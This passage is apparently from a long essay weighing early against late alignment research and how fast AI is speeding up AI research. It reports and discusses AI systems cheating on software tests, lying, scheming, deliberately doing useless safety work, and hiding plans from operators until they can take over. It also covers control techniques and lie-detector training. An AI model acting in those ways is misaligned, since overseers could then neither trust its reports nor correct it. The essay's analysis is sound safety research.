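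Some safety researchers make a similar argument for running experiments now. They think about 90% of the work that counts will take place between the training of the first AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and the moment its developer starts using it internally. Each day of delay then might cost the developer a billion dollars in revenue, and the developer may have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now. So it is worth spending months today to save days or even hours later. Today's experiments use poor stand-ins for the real systems, but they can show roughly which technique to try first and which people are good at which job. The software can also be reused.

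Greenblatt has roughly estimated how much time developers could lose by being unprepared. Quite optimistically, he imagines one year in which AI makes safety work three times faster and another in which it makes it ten times faster. That is 13 years of work in two, or 11 extra years. He then supposes that half the gain is lost because fitting AI into projects takes time, precautions slow the work, and safety work is hard to speed up. If preparation could cut the loss from a half to a quarter, it would save nearly three years' worth of work. The quarter is an illustration, and preparation could do little about some of these losses.

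Preparing also means postponing some work. If AI will soon be able to do the engineering, a researcher may be better off just writing a detailed plan for a large project now and spending the next six months on ten small ones.

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) extends this to research that humans have no hope of finishing. He argues that even a very incomplete research programme gives people something definite to hand to AI systems, and that without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He has in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to have and pursue goals. Methods such as looking inside language models are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

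Several people replying to Nesov point out how the handover could fail. Nikola Jurkovic notes that the AI systems will pursue a programme only if the company's leaders, or an AI they defer to, choose it, and concludes that researchers should work on their credibility as well as their theories. John Wentworth thinks leaders will matter little, because at least one company will keep selling access to models that are nearly the best available, which anyone can use to work on a neglected idea. Lucas Teixeira answers that companies will keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI can automate it. Jurkovic's advice looks safer, since it is useful even if Wentworth is right.

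Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepts that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guesses that short timelines make such research ten times less useful. People could spend the same hours on the safety of existing systems or on policy. He also suspects that theorists find Nesov's argument attractive because it lets them carry on as before.

### Whether early work studies the wrong systems

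People who prefer to wait can reply that this preparation may be for the wrong kind of AI. Ord's nearsightedness is the general form of this worry. Charbel-Raphaël adds that a mistaken theory could do harm if people hand it to AI systems that then build on it. Experiments on weak stand-ins carry a similar danger. One critic of the plan to spend months now to save days later thinks researchers would enter crunch time confident in wrong ideas, and might miss a fatal problem they would have noticed if they had started without those ideas. The plan's defender agrees this is a real problem and says senior researchers know not to trust the exact numbers, but junior ones often do.

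Theoretical work has the same problem. Nobody can yet test a theory of superintelligence on a real one, and a theorist can spend years studying an idealised agent that is unlike any system people build.

The reply counts much more against findings about one particular model than against skills and procedures. A company that has practised halting a deployment over a bad result, for instance, can do it again with a very different system. If Byrnes is right that early findings can influence the design of AI, researchers also have some say in which systems turn out to be the right ones to study. But that requires findings good enough to persuade developers to give up a profitable approach.

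### Whether AI labour makes up for lost time

Byrnes and Soares argue from what human researchers can do, but AI systems differ from human researchers in speed as well as number. Greenblatt guesses that systems as able as top human experts might work more than 30 times faster, which would make a large difference to Soares's toy model. At 30 times human speed, thinking that takes a person 25 years would take ten months.

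Simply adding more researchers helps much less. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026), Phil Trammell explains why automating research doesn't remove the need to do things in order. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them, test them and start again. A million AI researchers would likewise have to avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results. The number a project can use at once depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. Improving that technology is itself a research problem. He says hardly anyone has studied how tight this limit is.

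Some of Byrnes's reasons do become much weaker. Trammell notes that new copies of an AI system can start with everything the existing ones know, so nobody has to spend years training them. AI systems that write code quickly could also build many of the tools. But only advances such as faster chips will shorten training runs and long experiments, because each step has to wait for the one before. Theoretical work, which Soares considers the slowest research, needs few experiments, so fast AI could speed it up the most, if AI is any good at it.

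Soares would have another reason for doubt, because he thinks fields often advance when a new generation, brought up on slightly wrong ideas, finds a fresh way of looking at the problem. Copies of one model may be bad at this. Trammell points out that today's copies share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but someone would have to invest in this before crunch time ended.

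The calendar-time argument is strongest for work that requires people to understand or agree to something. If an AI produces a new theory of alignment in ten months, its developers still have to decide whether to believe it, and they read no faster than before. Persuading rival companies and governments to act on it could take even longer. AI labour also does little to help a safer design catch up with a dangerous one, because the developers of the dangerous design have AI labour too.

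## The case that extra research would change little

Byrnes and Soares doubt that late research can replace early research. Other people think extra research in crunch time would make little difference even if everyone had prepared for it. Some of them think alignment is too hard for any AI that people could trust to solve. Others think it is so easy, or so good for business, that companies will manage it without special effort. Still others think the outcome depends on how much time people have, and that the research will get done if they have enough.

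These views can't all be right, but someone unsure which to believe may still have little hope for extra research. If they think there is a 40% chance that alignment is too hard and a 30% chance that it is easy, that leaves only a 30% chance that extra research could change the outcome.

### If alignment is too hard

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and would admit this if it were honest. They argue that an AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody can trust such an AI until someone has solved alignment. Josh Clymer quotes the passage in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*.

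Their online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, adds that people couldn't recognise a correct solution. In 70 years, scientists have made only a little progress towards understanding intelligence well enough to build it deliberately. Yudkowsky and Soares think any AI able to finish that work would also be able to deceive people about it. Catching some of its errors wouldn't be enough, because developers who reject each plan in which they find a flaw will eventually get a plan too complicated for them to find its flaws.

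They don't expect companies to respond well even to blatant warnings. In a story they find all too plausible, a young AI keeps telling its developers that it will betray them when it matures. The developers blame alarmist writing in its training data and train it to stop saying so.

John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI is hostile. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares developers to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, and doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible. Such a client can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, so he can't train an AI to think like the expert. He also can't learn from his mistakes, because he won't notice them.

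*Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) describes how this could happen at an AI company. An early AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company's safety team has only worked on current systems, and nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test the ideas on. The company therefore believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

However, Wentworth thinks a client with partial knowledge does better than one with none, so he advises anyone who hopes to hand alignment to AI to become more expert in it first. His advice supports those who want the work done early, but late research could still help somewhat if it teaches the people in charge what to ask for.

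A reviewer of Wentworth's essay answers that checking an idea is easier than inventing it, because otherwise someone who had fully solved alignment could not convince anybody. But the reviewer accepts that a reckless company might ask its AI about alignment and then carry out the reckless plan it suggests.

Clymer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about how capable the AI has to be, because no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. He would start with a system that developers can trust on machine-learning research that takes a human expert 12 months, and have it build one they can trust on 24-month projects. Many copies of the weaker system could work together to grade the stronger one. The weaker system could also collect hard forecasting questions from the past and withhold the answers, which would let it grade forecasts it couldn't have made.

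A critic replied that Clymer was assuming a solution to the problem, because Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where an automatic check can catch it, and there was no comparable check for whether a change to an AI would make it follow instructions better. Other sceptics expect the process of each AI aligning its successor to fail when a system can build its successor but can't align it, because capability is much easier to verify than alignment.

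Clymer accepts that AI systems may be scheming by the time they can do a year's research, but he doesn't see how anyone can be confident of it, and he objects to Yudkowsky putting the chance of AI takeover above 98%. The value of extra research depends heavily on this disagreement. If the chain has even a one-in-three chance of starting safely, people could still influence many possible futures, and only someone about as confident as Yudkowsky can dismiss those futures.

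### What experiments could still achieve

Carlsmith considers several reasons to think experiments can't teach people how to align a superintelligence. One is that nobody can safely run the most important experiment, which is to give the system a real chance to take over and see whether it does. He replies that people often predict behaviour they haven't seen. For example, before handing his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. Bob is easier to predict than a superintelligence, since he has ordinary human motives and hasn't been studying how people test him. But the example does show that being unable to run the experiment safely isn't a decisive objection by itself.

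Another objection is that experiments may reveal a fault without fixing it, so developers would keep adjusting the system until the fault no longer showed. Carlsmith thinks this risk depends on how developers use the test. Training a model to pass a lie detector puts far more pressure on it to fool the detector than using the detector only to check the finished model.

Some people also believe that the builders of a superintelligence, like those of a rocket, must understand every part extremely well. Carlsmith agrees that building a superintelligence safely will take deep understanding, but says that if AI systems do the building, they could be the ones who have it. He also asks how much the first rockets and nuclear reactors relied on theory that no experiment or proof could check. He thinks all these replies are stronger for an alignment MVP, which would be much less powerful than a superintelligence.

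Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that neither humans nor an alignment MVP could align superintelligence, Carlsmith thinks research would still be useful for showing people this. They could then decide never to build superintelligence, or try to enhance human researchers first. The fastest form of enhancement would be whole brain emulation, running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. An emulated researcher might have human values from the start.

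Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect the companies to listen to the evidence, because they think the companies already ignore obvious warnings. The evidence would probably have to persuade governments or the public instead.

It is hard to say what would change the minds of people who think alignment is too hard. Carlsmith points out that some of them expect any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans to scheme by default. They should be surprised if such a system works for months, under tests designed to expose scheming, without showing any sign of it, but they could always answer that it was hiding its intentions. Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in AI progress, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case is unfalsifiable in an essay reproduced with comments in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*.

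The charge is fair when applied to the claim about hidden motives, but other parts of the argument are easier to test. The claim that only a superhuman mind can make progress would lose support if human-level systems settled an old dispute in alignment theory and the sceptical experts on both sides accepted the answer. Wentworth's claim about ignorant clients would look weaker if ordinary people, with an AI's help, could reliably identify good graduate-level work in economics.

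### If companies will solve it anyway

The opposite view is that alignment is already going well. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025), the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he is fairly, but not fully, convinced that developers are succeeding in making AI systems do what they intend. He thinks today's tools will probably be enough. He says developers should still take all the obvious precautions, but he would like people to give more attention to other problems, such as factory farming and the welfare of digital minds.

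He had expected that training AI systems ever harder to earn high scores would make them pursue those scores ruthlessly. Instead, models have become better at following their developers' intentions. They sometimes cheat to get a reward, but less than he expected, and each release seems to do it less.

Garriga-Alonso also thinks some well-known examples of misbehaviour are misleading. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a trading agent running on ChatGPT learned of a coming merger and, under pressure from its colleagues, bought shares illegally. He believes it was doing what it thought its managers wanted. The agent almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when its instructions strongly encouraged them.

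This is reassuring about AI systems that receive clear instructions, but less so about superintelligence, because developers would have to forbid dangerous acts they may not have thought of.

He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, and it didn't learn to fool the detector even though they never updated the detector during training. This supports Garriga-Alonso's case, because Carlsmith would expect this kind of training to create the most pressure towards deception. But a single success doesn't show that the method will work on a system that understands the detector better than the detector's designers do.

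The biggest objection he sees is that current systems may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide their plans when they reason in writing, unless developers have trained them to, and that nobody had seen them plot a takeover in that reasoning. His answer was about the models of 2025 and could prove wrong for later ones.

Several other researchers share his good opinion of the models but not his conclusion. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike recalls that it wasn't obvious whether models would stay aligned as the use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, grew rapidly. He was worried by early models with a lot of this training, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet,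 which cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3, which lied often. He now thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable, but Transformer quotes him in *No, alignment isn't solved* as saying that people still have to do the work.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a new model makes half as many serious mistakes per task but each does ten times as much damage, the expected damage per task is five times as high.

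### What customers would pay for

A related argument is that companies will solve alignment because nobody wants to buy a dangerous product. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak partly agrees, because he expects safety to become essential to a product's usefulness as AI systems act more on their own. But he thinks the market will adapt too slowly and that the technical work also takes time.

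Carlsmith also expects some help from commercial demand. Many companies will want AI systems that do trustworthy research in biology or physics, and he thinks much of alignment research is similar enough to benefit from the companies' efforts to check that work. However, AI might automate AI research well before it automates the other sciences, in which case this help could arrive after most of crunch time had passed.

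Even a fast market would mainly reward safety that customers can see. A company that sells a coding agent will lose business if the agent deletes people's files, but it won't lose business today if the agent would sabotage an alignment experiment in two years. The company can also train away whatever misbehaviour people notice, so its models will look better aligned after every release whether or not their underlying goals have improved. Customers' complaints may therefore reduce the visible warnings without making the models safer in the situations that matter most.

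Evidence could refute Garriga-Alonso's view. It would be hard to defend if models began to plan a takeover in their private reasoning without encouragement, or if lie detectors stopped working on more capable models. It would look stronger if outside researchers spent a few years searching popular products for hidden dangerous goals and found none, using methods that could find such goals when other people had planted them. The commercial argument would fail if the researchers found serious dangers in products whose makers and customers had noticed nothing wrong.

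Even a solvable problem can benefit from extra work. Transformer reports that Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments were willing to coordinate internationally and safety work received much more money and effort. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". But his 7% estimate assumes both coordination and more research, and some advocates of a pause would attribute nearly all of the reduction to coordination.

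### If time matters and research does not

These advocates doubt that companies will switch their efforts to alignment during crunch time. Companies assign only a small minority of their human researchers to alignment now, and the advocates ask why that should be so if it would make sense to assign most human-level AI systems to it later. The leading company says it has to keep up with its rivals, and it will be able to say the same in crunch time, with the next company only a few months behind. One critic thinks we would probably die even if companies carried out the plan as they usually describe it.

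On this view, a few extra researchers can't save a company that is moving too fast. But if governments stopped development of more capable AI, there would be years for safety work and much less competition for the people who could do it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a moratorium lasting decades. They can also argue that alignment is too hard for AI to solve, because a long enough moratorium would give people time to solve it without AI.

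One reply is that the companies don't have to shift more resources to alignment. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment both before and after it has human-level AI. That 5% will produce far more research afterwards, and alignment might keep up with capabilities. This only works if AI speeds up alignment research about as much as it does capabilities research, or if alignment is the easier of the two.

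A ban on training more powerful models wouldn't by itself move anyone into safety research. Companies could use their existing systems to serve more customers, and some of their researchers might leave for other industries. Somebody would still have to decide what safety work to do, pay for it and find people able to do it.

Cotra, who would like a long slowdown, told 80,000 Hours that using AI for safety is compatible with pausing just before an intelligence explosion. She sees it partly as what people would do during the pause. It also makes pausing less all-or-nothing, because a company or country can move some of its AI labour from capabilities to safety without stopping all capabilities work.

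Once people think this way, Cotra expects them to find that going a little further with capabilities is sometimes worthwhile. For instance, they might stop at a system that can't do much for biodefence, then develop that ability while holding back others. If they chose well, they would get much more help from a system they could still control. She imagines many small pauses and changes of direction during the period. She would rather capabilities rise slowly for ten years than stop for ten years and then start again, which could cause a sudden jump.

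Research also affects how long a slowdown needs to be. Suppose, as an illustration, that making the next generation safe takes 30 units of progress and that researchers make 10 units a year. They need three years. If extra effort raises their pace to 12 units a year, they need

30 / 12 = 2.5 years.

Six months could determine whether governments agree to a slowdown, or whether it holds. Clymer suggests that a short domestic or international pause might be enough, because one year of automated research could accomplish more than ten years of human research. Carlsmith worries that a sustained global pause is unlikely and thinks it would be unwise to rely on one.

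Research could also help bring about a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI would have to judge when that was needed, and good evidence about its systems could affect its judgement, though the company might ignore the evidence.

Extra time would be worth much less if AI systems refused to help with safety research. Cotra describes a case in which misaligned systems work willingly on capabilities but deliberately do nothing useful for safety. She hopes companies would have to tell the public and the news would lead to a slowdown. But she calls this a bad world even with a long slowdown, because people would have to do all the protective work without AI help. She is fairly optimistic that researchers could still get useful work out of early systems by using control techniques,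 safeguards that limit the harm an untrustworthy AI can do. Researchers would have to develop those techniques even if there were a pause.

The belief that only time matters would be less plausible if a research finding led a company or government to slow down, because the research would have created the extra time. A long slowdown in which safety work hardly grew would be evidence against the belief that more time automatically brings more safety work. But if several well-staffed safety teams had excellent methods ready and their companies released dangerous systems before using those methods, advocates of a pause would have a strong case.

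### Whether the plan gives companies an excuse

Some critics think the plan to use AI for alignment also does harm, because it gives companies an excuse to move fast. A company that says its next system will solve the safety problem has a reason to build that system sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's "superalignment" programme, which was built around this idea, collapsed after its researchers raised concerns about the company's negligence. They add that Anthropic now seems to treat the same idea as a central part of its strategy.

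Carlsmith shares the worry about excuses, but he wants to judge whether the plan is good separately from how people will misuse it. If the plan is good, he thinks people should say so clearly and find other ways to prevent the misuse. That is a reasonable rule for honest argument, but someone deciding whether to join a company's safety team still has to consider whether their work will mostly make the company look responsible.

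The plan could also make people complacent. Yudkowsky and Soares warn outsiders not to assume that a rich company full of technical experts must secretly know what it is doing. Banks were still demanding gibberish passwords in 2025, although the man who wrote the old official American guidelines recommending them had apologised in 2017. To counter complacency, Carlsmith asks for specific accounts of how people would responsibly hand work to AI, including the large amount of human work that has to come first, and not just a promise that AI systems will solve our problems.

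He is less convincing about whether the plan distracts people from capability restraint. He thinks using AI for safety deserves at least a substantial part of the total effort, so he concludes that it is not a distraction. Someone who thinks restraint should get nearly all of that effort will not accept the premise.

Even if the AI systems behave well, people who hand over more and more of their safety work may come to depend on the systems and understand less of what is going on, which would leave them less able to cope with a later problem. Carlsmith worries about this a bit, but expects the direct benefits to be larger as long as the systems do broadly what people intend.

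The critics' charge is stronger against the companies' plan than against additional research. The companies have already adopted the plan and will probably continue with it whether or not a few hundred more people help. Extra researchers could make the plan less dangerous, but their presence and successes could also make it a better excuse. The plan is not just an excuse if a company says beforehand which findings would make it stop, and then stops when researchers report one. The critics are probably right about a company that can't name any result that would change its schedule.

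## How long crunch time lasts and which abilities arrive first

The companies' plan can't work, even at a company that sincerely means to carry it out, unless crunch time lasts long enough to use. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says the plan needs a period in which AI systems are good enough to transform safety research but not yet uncontrollable. She says people have to be able to notice this period as they approach it, and it has to last at least six months or a year even if no one drastically slows AI development.

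Cotra gives no calculation for the six months, but an organisation could plausibly waste a shorter period. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, imagined a company that hadn't planned ahead debating what to do until the time had nearly run out. Cotra saw a similar risk at Open Philanthropy, where a junior employee usually finds a project and then has to convince two to four layers of managers. She didn't know what process could approve a billion-dollar grant for AI labour.

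### A jump within days or weeks

Cotra says the plan fails if an AI system becomes superintelligent within days or weeks of crossing some threshold of generality. People probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

Yudkowsky argued about such a jump in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano expected slightly weaker systems to change the world a great deal before the strongest ones arrived. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He accepted that every invention has forerunners. For example, physicists had a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before they had one that could. But he denied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than a tenth of our impact.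 He also thought an AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would wait until it could hide all of them before it attacked.

The chimpanzee example shows that a small change in design can produce a large change in ability, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly AI developers would make a similar jump. Steady progress so far is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects progress to look steady until the end. But AI noticeably speeding up a company's research while people still run it is the kind of partial effect Christiano had in mind.

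### Systems that are good at AI research and little else

The plan can also fail because abilities arrive in an unlucky order. Cotra imagines AI systems that are brilliant at AI research but useless for anything else, even very similar safety research. In her most extreme case, the only thing they can do is make later systems learn from fewer examples. People might know for six months or a year that crunch time had begun and still have no way to use that time.

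Wiblin objected that such a narrow system wouldn't be very troubling in itself, because it couldn't take over or invent weapons. Cotra replied that the trouble would come at the end, when the narrow systems might hit on a new design or training method, almost by blind search, and produce a general system that improved extremely quickly. Developers would then face the sudden jump after all, without having had any help in the months before it.

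A milder version seems more likely. Cotra expects AI systems to be worse at a job the less it resembles machine-learning research or software engineering. When she gave the interview, AI helped her much less with grant decisions than it helped her friends with machine learning. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where developers can recognise success quickly, such as coding, where they can run the code to see if it works. Someone can read and approve a proposal for a biodefence project in an hour, so developers can train an AI to write good proposals. It is much harder to train one to manage thousands of people and robots for the year it takes to carry out the proposal.

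Safety research could fall behind capabilities research because developers can usually measure capability more easily than safety. Some people who study AI risk expect the gap to be widest when AI is mildly or moderately superhuman. Before that, automation is too slow in every field for one to get far ahead. Much later, AI may be good enough at everything for the gap to shrink.

Dangerous abilities might also arrive before the abilities needed to counter them. Wiblin's example is a specialised model that designs new viruses before any model understands medicine and society well enough to work out a defence. Cotra answers that people should specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at later. Stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, for example, takes a long time however clever the planners are.

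Developers could use AI systems that are good at AI research to fill these gaps, as Cotra hopes, but filling them would take up part of crunch time. For alignment, the most worrying gap would be in work that is hard to check, because early skill at coding wouldn't show that AI systems could do such work.

### Forecasts of the pace after full automation

In February 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that within four years AI would be able to do everything needed to run an AI company, and a 50% chance within eight. The company might then have the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times faster than a person. His median guess was that AI progress would run about 20 times faster than before, for some months or years. But he gave a 25% chance that it would run little or no faster, mainly because the researchers might all be waiting to run experiments on the same chips.

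Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI would probably surpass the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely. Once AI has automated all or nearly all of AI research, she thinks progress that would otherwise have taken 10, 20 or 30 years might take a year or two, or even six months. The speed-up could therefore range from fivefold (ten years of progress in two) to sixtyfold (30 years in six months). Her default expectation is that vastly superhuman AI would follow about 12 months after AI research is automated, assuming nobody slows down on purpose.

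Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, made a more limited estimate in 2023. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, guessed that better software had produced about half of AI progress in the previous five years, with the rest coming from more computing power. He thought software progress might become ten times faster once AI could fully automate AI research, unless diminishing returns or other bottlenecks prevented it. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, total progress would then be

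0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5

times as fast as before. Cotra points out that AI would need to automate chip factories as well to speed up the other half, and expects that to come later.

These forecasts are little more than informed guesses. Nobody has seen a fully automated AI company, and the answer depends heavily on how much progress researchers can make without more chips.

### When less time means less research

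A faster crunch time is shorter, but it doesn't necessarily contain less safety research. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI systems become uncontrollable after ten years' worth of capabilities progress at the old pace. If capabilities research runs *c* times faster than before and safety research *s* times faster, crunch time lasts 10/*c* years, and the safety research done in it is worth

10 × *s*/*c*

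years at the old pace.

| Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of safety research | Length of crunch time | Safety research done, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 years | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 6 months | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 6 months | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 years | 4 |

The six-month period in the second row contains as much safety research as the two-year period in the first, and more than twice as much as the two-year period in the last. How well safety research keeps up can therefore matter more than the length of crunch time.

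Calendar time still matters for work that AI can't speed up. If each test of a new training method takes three months and can't start until the previous test's result is known, researchers can run eight tests in two years but only two in six months.

Computing power limits both kinds of research. By Amdahl's law, a twentyfold speed-up is impossible if even 6% of the work continues at its old pace, and waiting for experiments could easily take up more than 6%. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that OpenAI used about 50% of its computing power for experiments, 25% for large training runs and 25% for customers. He imagined that after automation a company might use 60% for experiments, 20% for training and 20% for running its AI workers. On those figures, a much larger workforce would have only a fifth more computing power for experiments until the company got more chips. The AI researchers would have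 to choose their experiments much better or learn as much from smaller ones.

A shortage of chips could help safety. Carlsmith notes that many safety experiments need less computing power than capabilities experiments, so a shortage might slow capabilities more and make crunch time longer. The danger is a limit that mainly affects safety. If AI systems can judge new capabilities by a score but people have to read and think about each safety result, the scenario in the third row of the table becomes quite realistic.

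### Whether crunch time has begun

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure, which comes from the research institute Epoch AI and runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. "Leads" is level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, collaboration, or above, and none was at level 5.

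Anthropic made this estimate itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky.

Claude's share of the work is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. In practice Claude also helps with much of the rest, but people can still slow research down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the new bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much code.

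In August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The best evidence from outside Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times.

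METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very uncertain about that figure. The estimate may be consistent with Anthropic's August statement. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. This calculation is rough because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period.

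Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with a weaker model, they had said about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and an earlier METR trial supports that caution. Software developers in the trial, which Cotra discussed on the podcast, worked more slowly when they had AI. Even if individual employees were 12 times as productive, the company wouldn't necessarily progress 12 times faster.

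METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

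People disagree about how much to conclude from all this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successor without human help, less than a year away. He notes that a twofold speed-up has come several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of an intelligence explosion, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. The extrapolation deserves little weight because it relies on a single estimate of the speed-up, which could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' surprise is more informative, because it suggests that people may underestimate how soon the next increase will come.

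OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that could advance both deep learning and alignment. This is the company's own account of its goal, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

Under Cotra's narrow definition, crunch time begins once AI has automated nearly all AI research. That had not happened at Anthropic by October 2026, and METR found that people were still using AI mostly as an assistant. More loosely, crunch time is a period when AI greatly speeds up AI research, and the early part of that period had probably begun. But at twice the old pace, ten years of progress would take five years. If the speed-up grows slowly, safety researchers will have useful AI systems for much longer than Cotra's 12 months.

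### Whether people would notice

Cotra's plan also depends on people noticing the acceleration in time, and Anthropic's example is not reassuring. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one sudden jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models, and outsiders learned about it because Anthropic chose to give METR access.

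*When AI Builds AI*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Existing benchmarks are not enough, and almost all the other evidence is what companies choose to publish. Cotra adds that benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. She wants companies to publish their best internal scores every three months or so, whether or not they release a product. She also wants to know what fraction of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. A rising fraction would show that AI was becoming more capable and that people were trusting it with more decisions.

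Waiting for full automation would be a mistake. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objects that the company overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy has been crossed too. So the warning she wanted may already have come, while AI still needed a lot of human help.

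### What would show that there is enough time

Repeated measurements would be more useful than another forecast. If outside assessors found a twofold speed-up one year and a threefold one the next, developers could reasonably plan for a crunch time of years. If the speed-up rose from twofold to tenfold within a quarter, they should assume they had months at most. The assessors would need to study several companies, including their unreleased models.

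They would also have to measure safety research separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking automation's effects on both progress and oversight, because existing data may not show whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. One test would be to give safety teams the newest model at different times and compare how soon they finish similar projects. If the model greatly sped up projects with a benchmark but didn't speed up harder ones, the abilities would be arriving in the wrong order.

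The strongest evidence for a usable crunch time would be for AI systems that make safety researchers several times faster, on hard-to-check work as well as experiments, to arrive at least six months before systems that can defeat the safeguards around them in realistic tests. If the latter came first, or only a few weeks later, the companies would have no crunch time to use unless they paused development to create it.

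## How well AI systems now do alignment research

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave research problems to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents did very well on scored problems, where they could try a method, get a score and try again, but badly on open questions, where people had to judge the answers.

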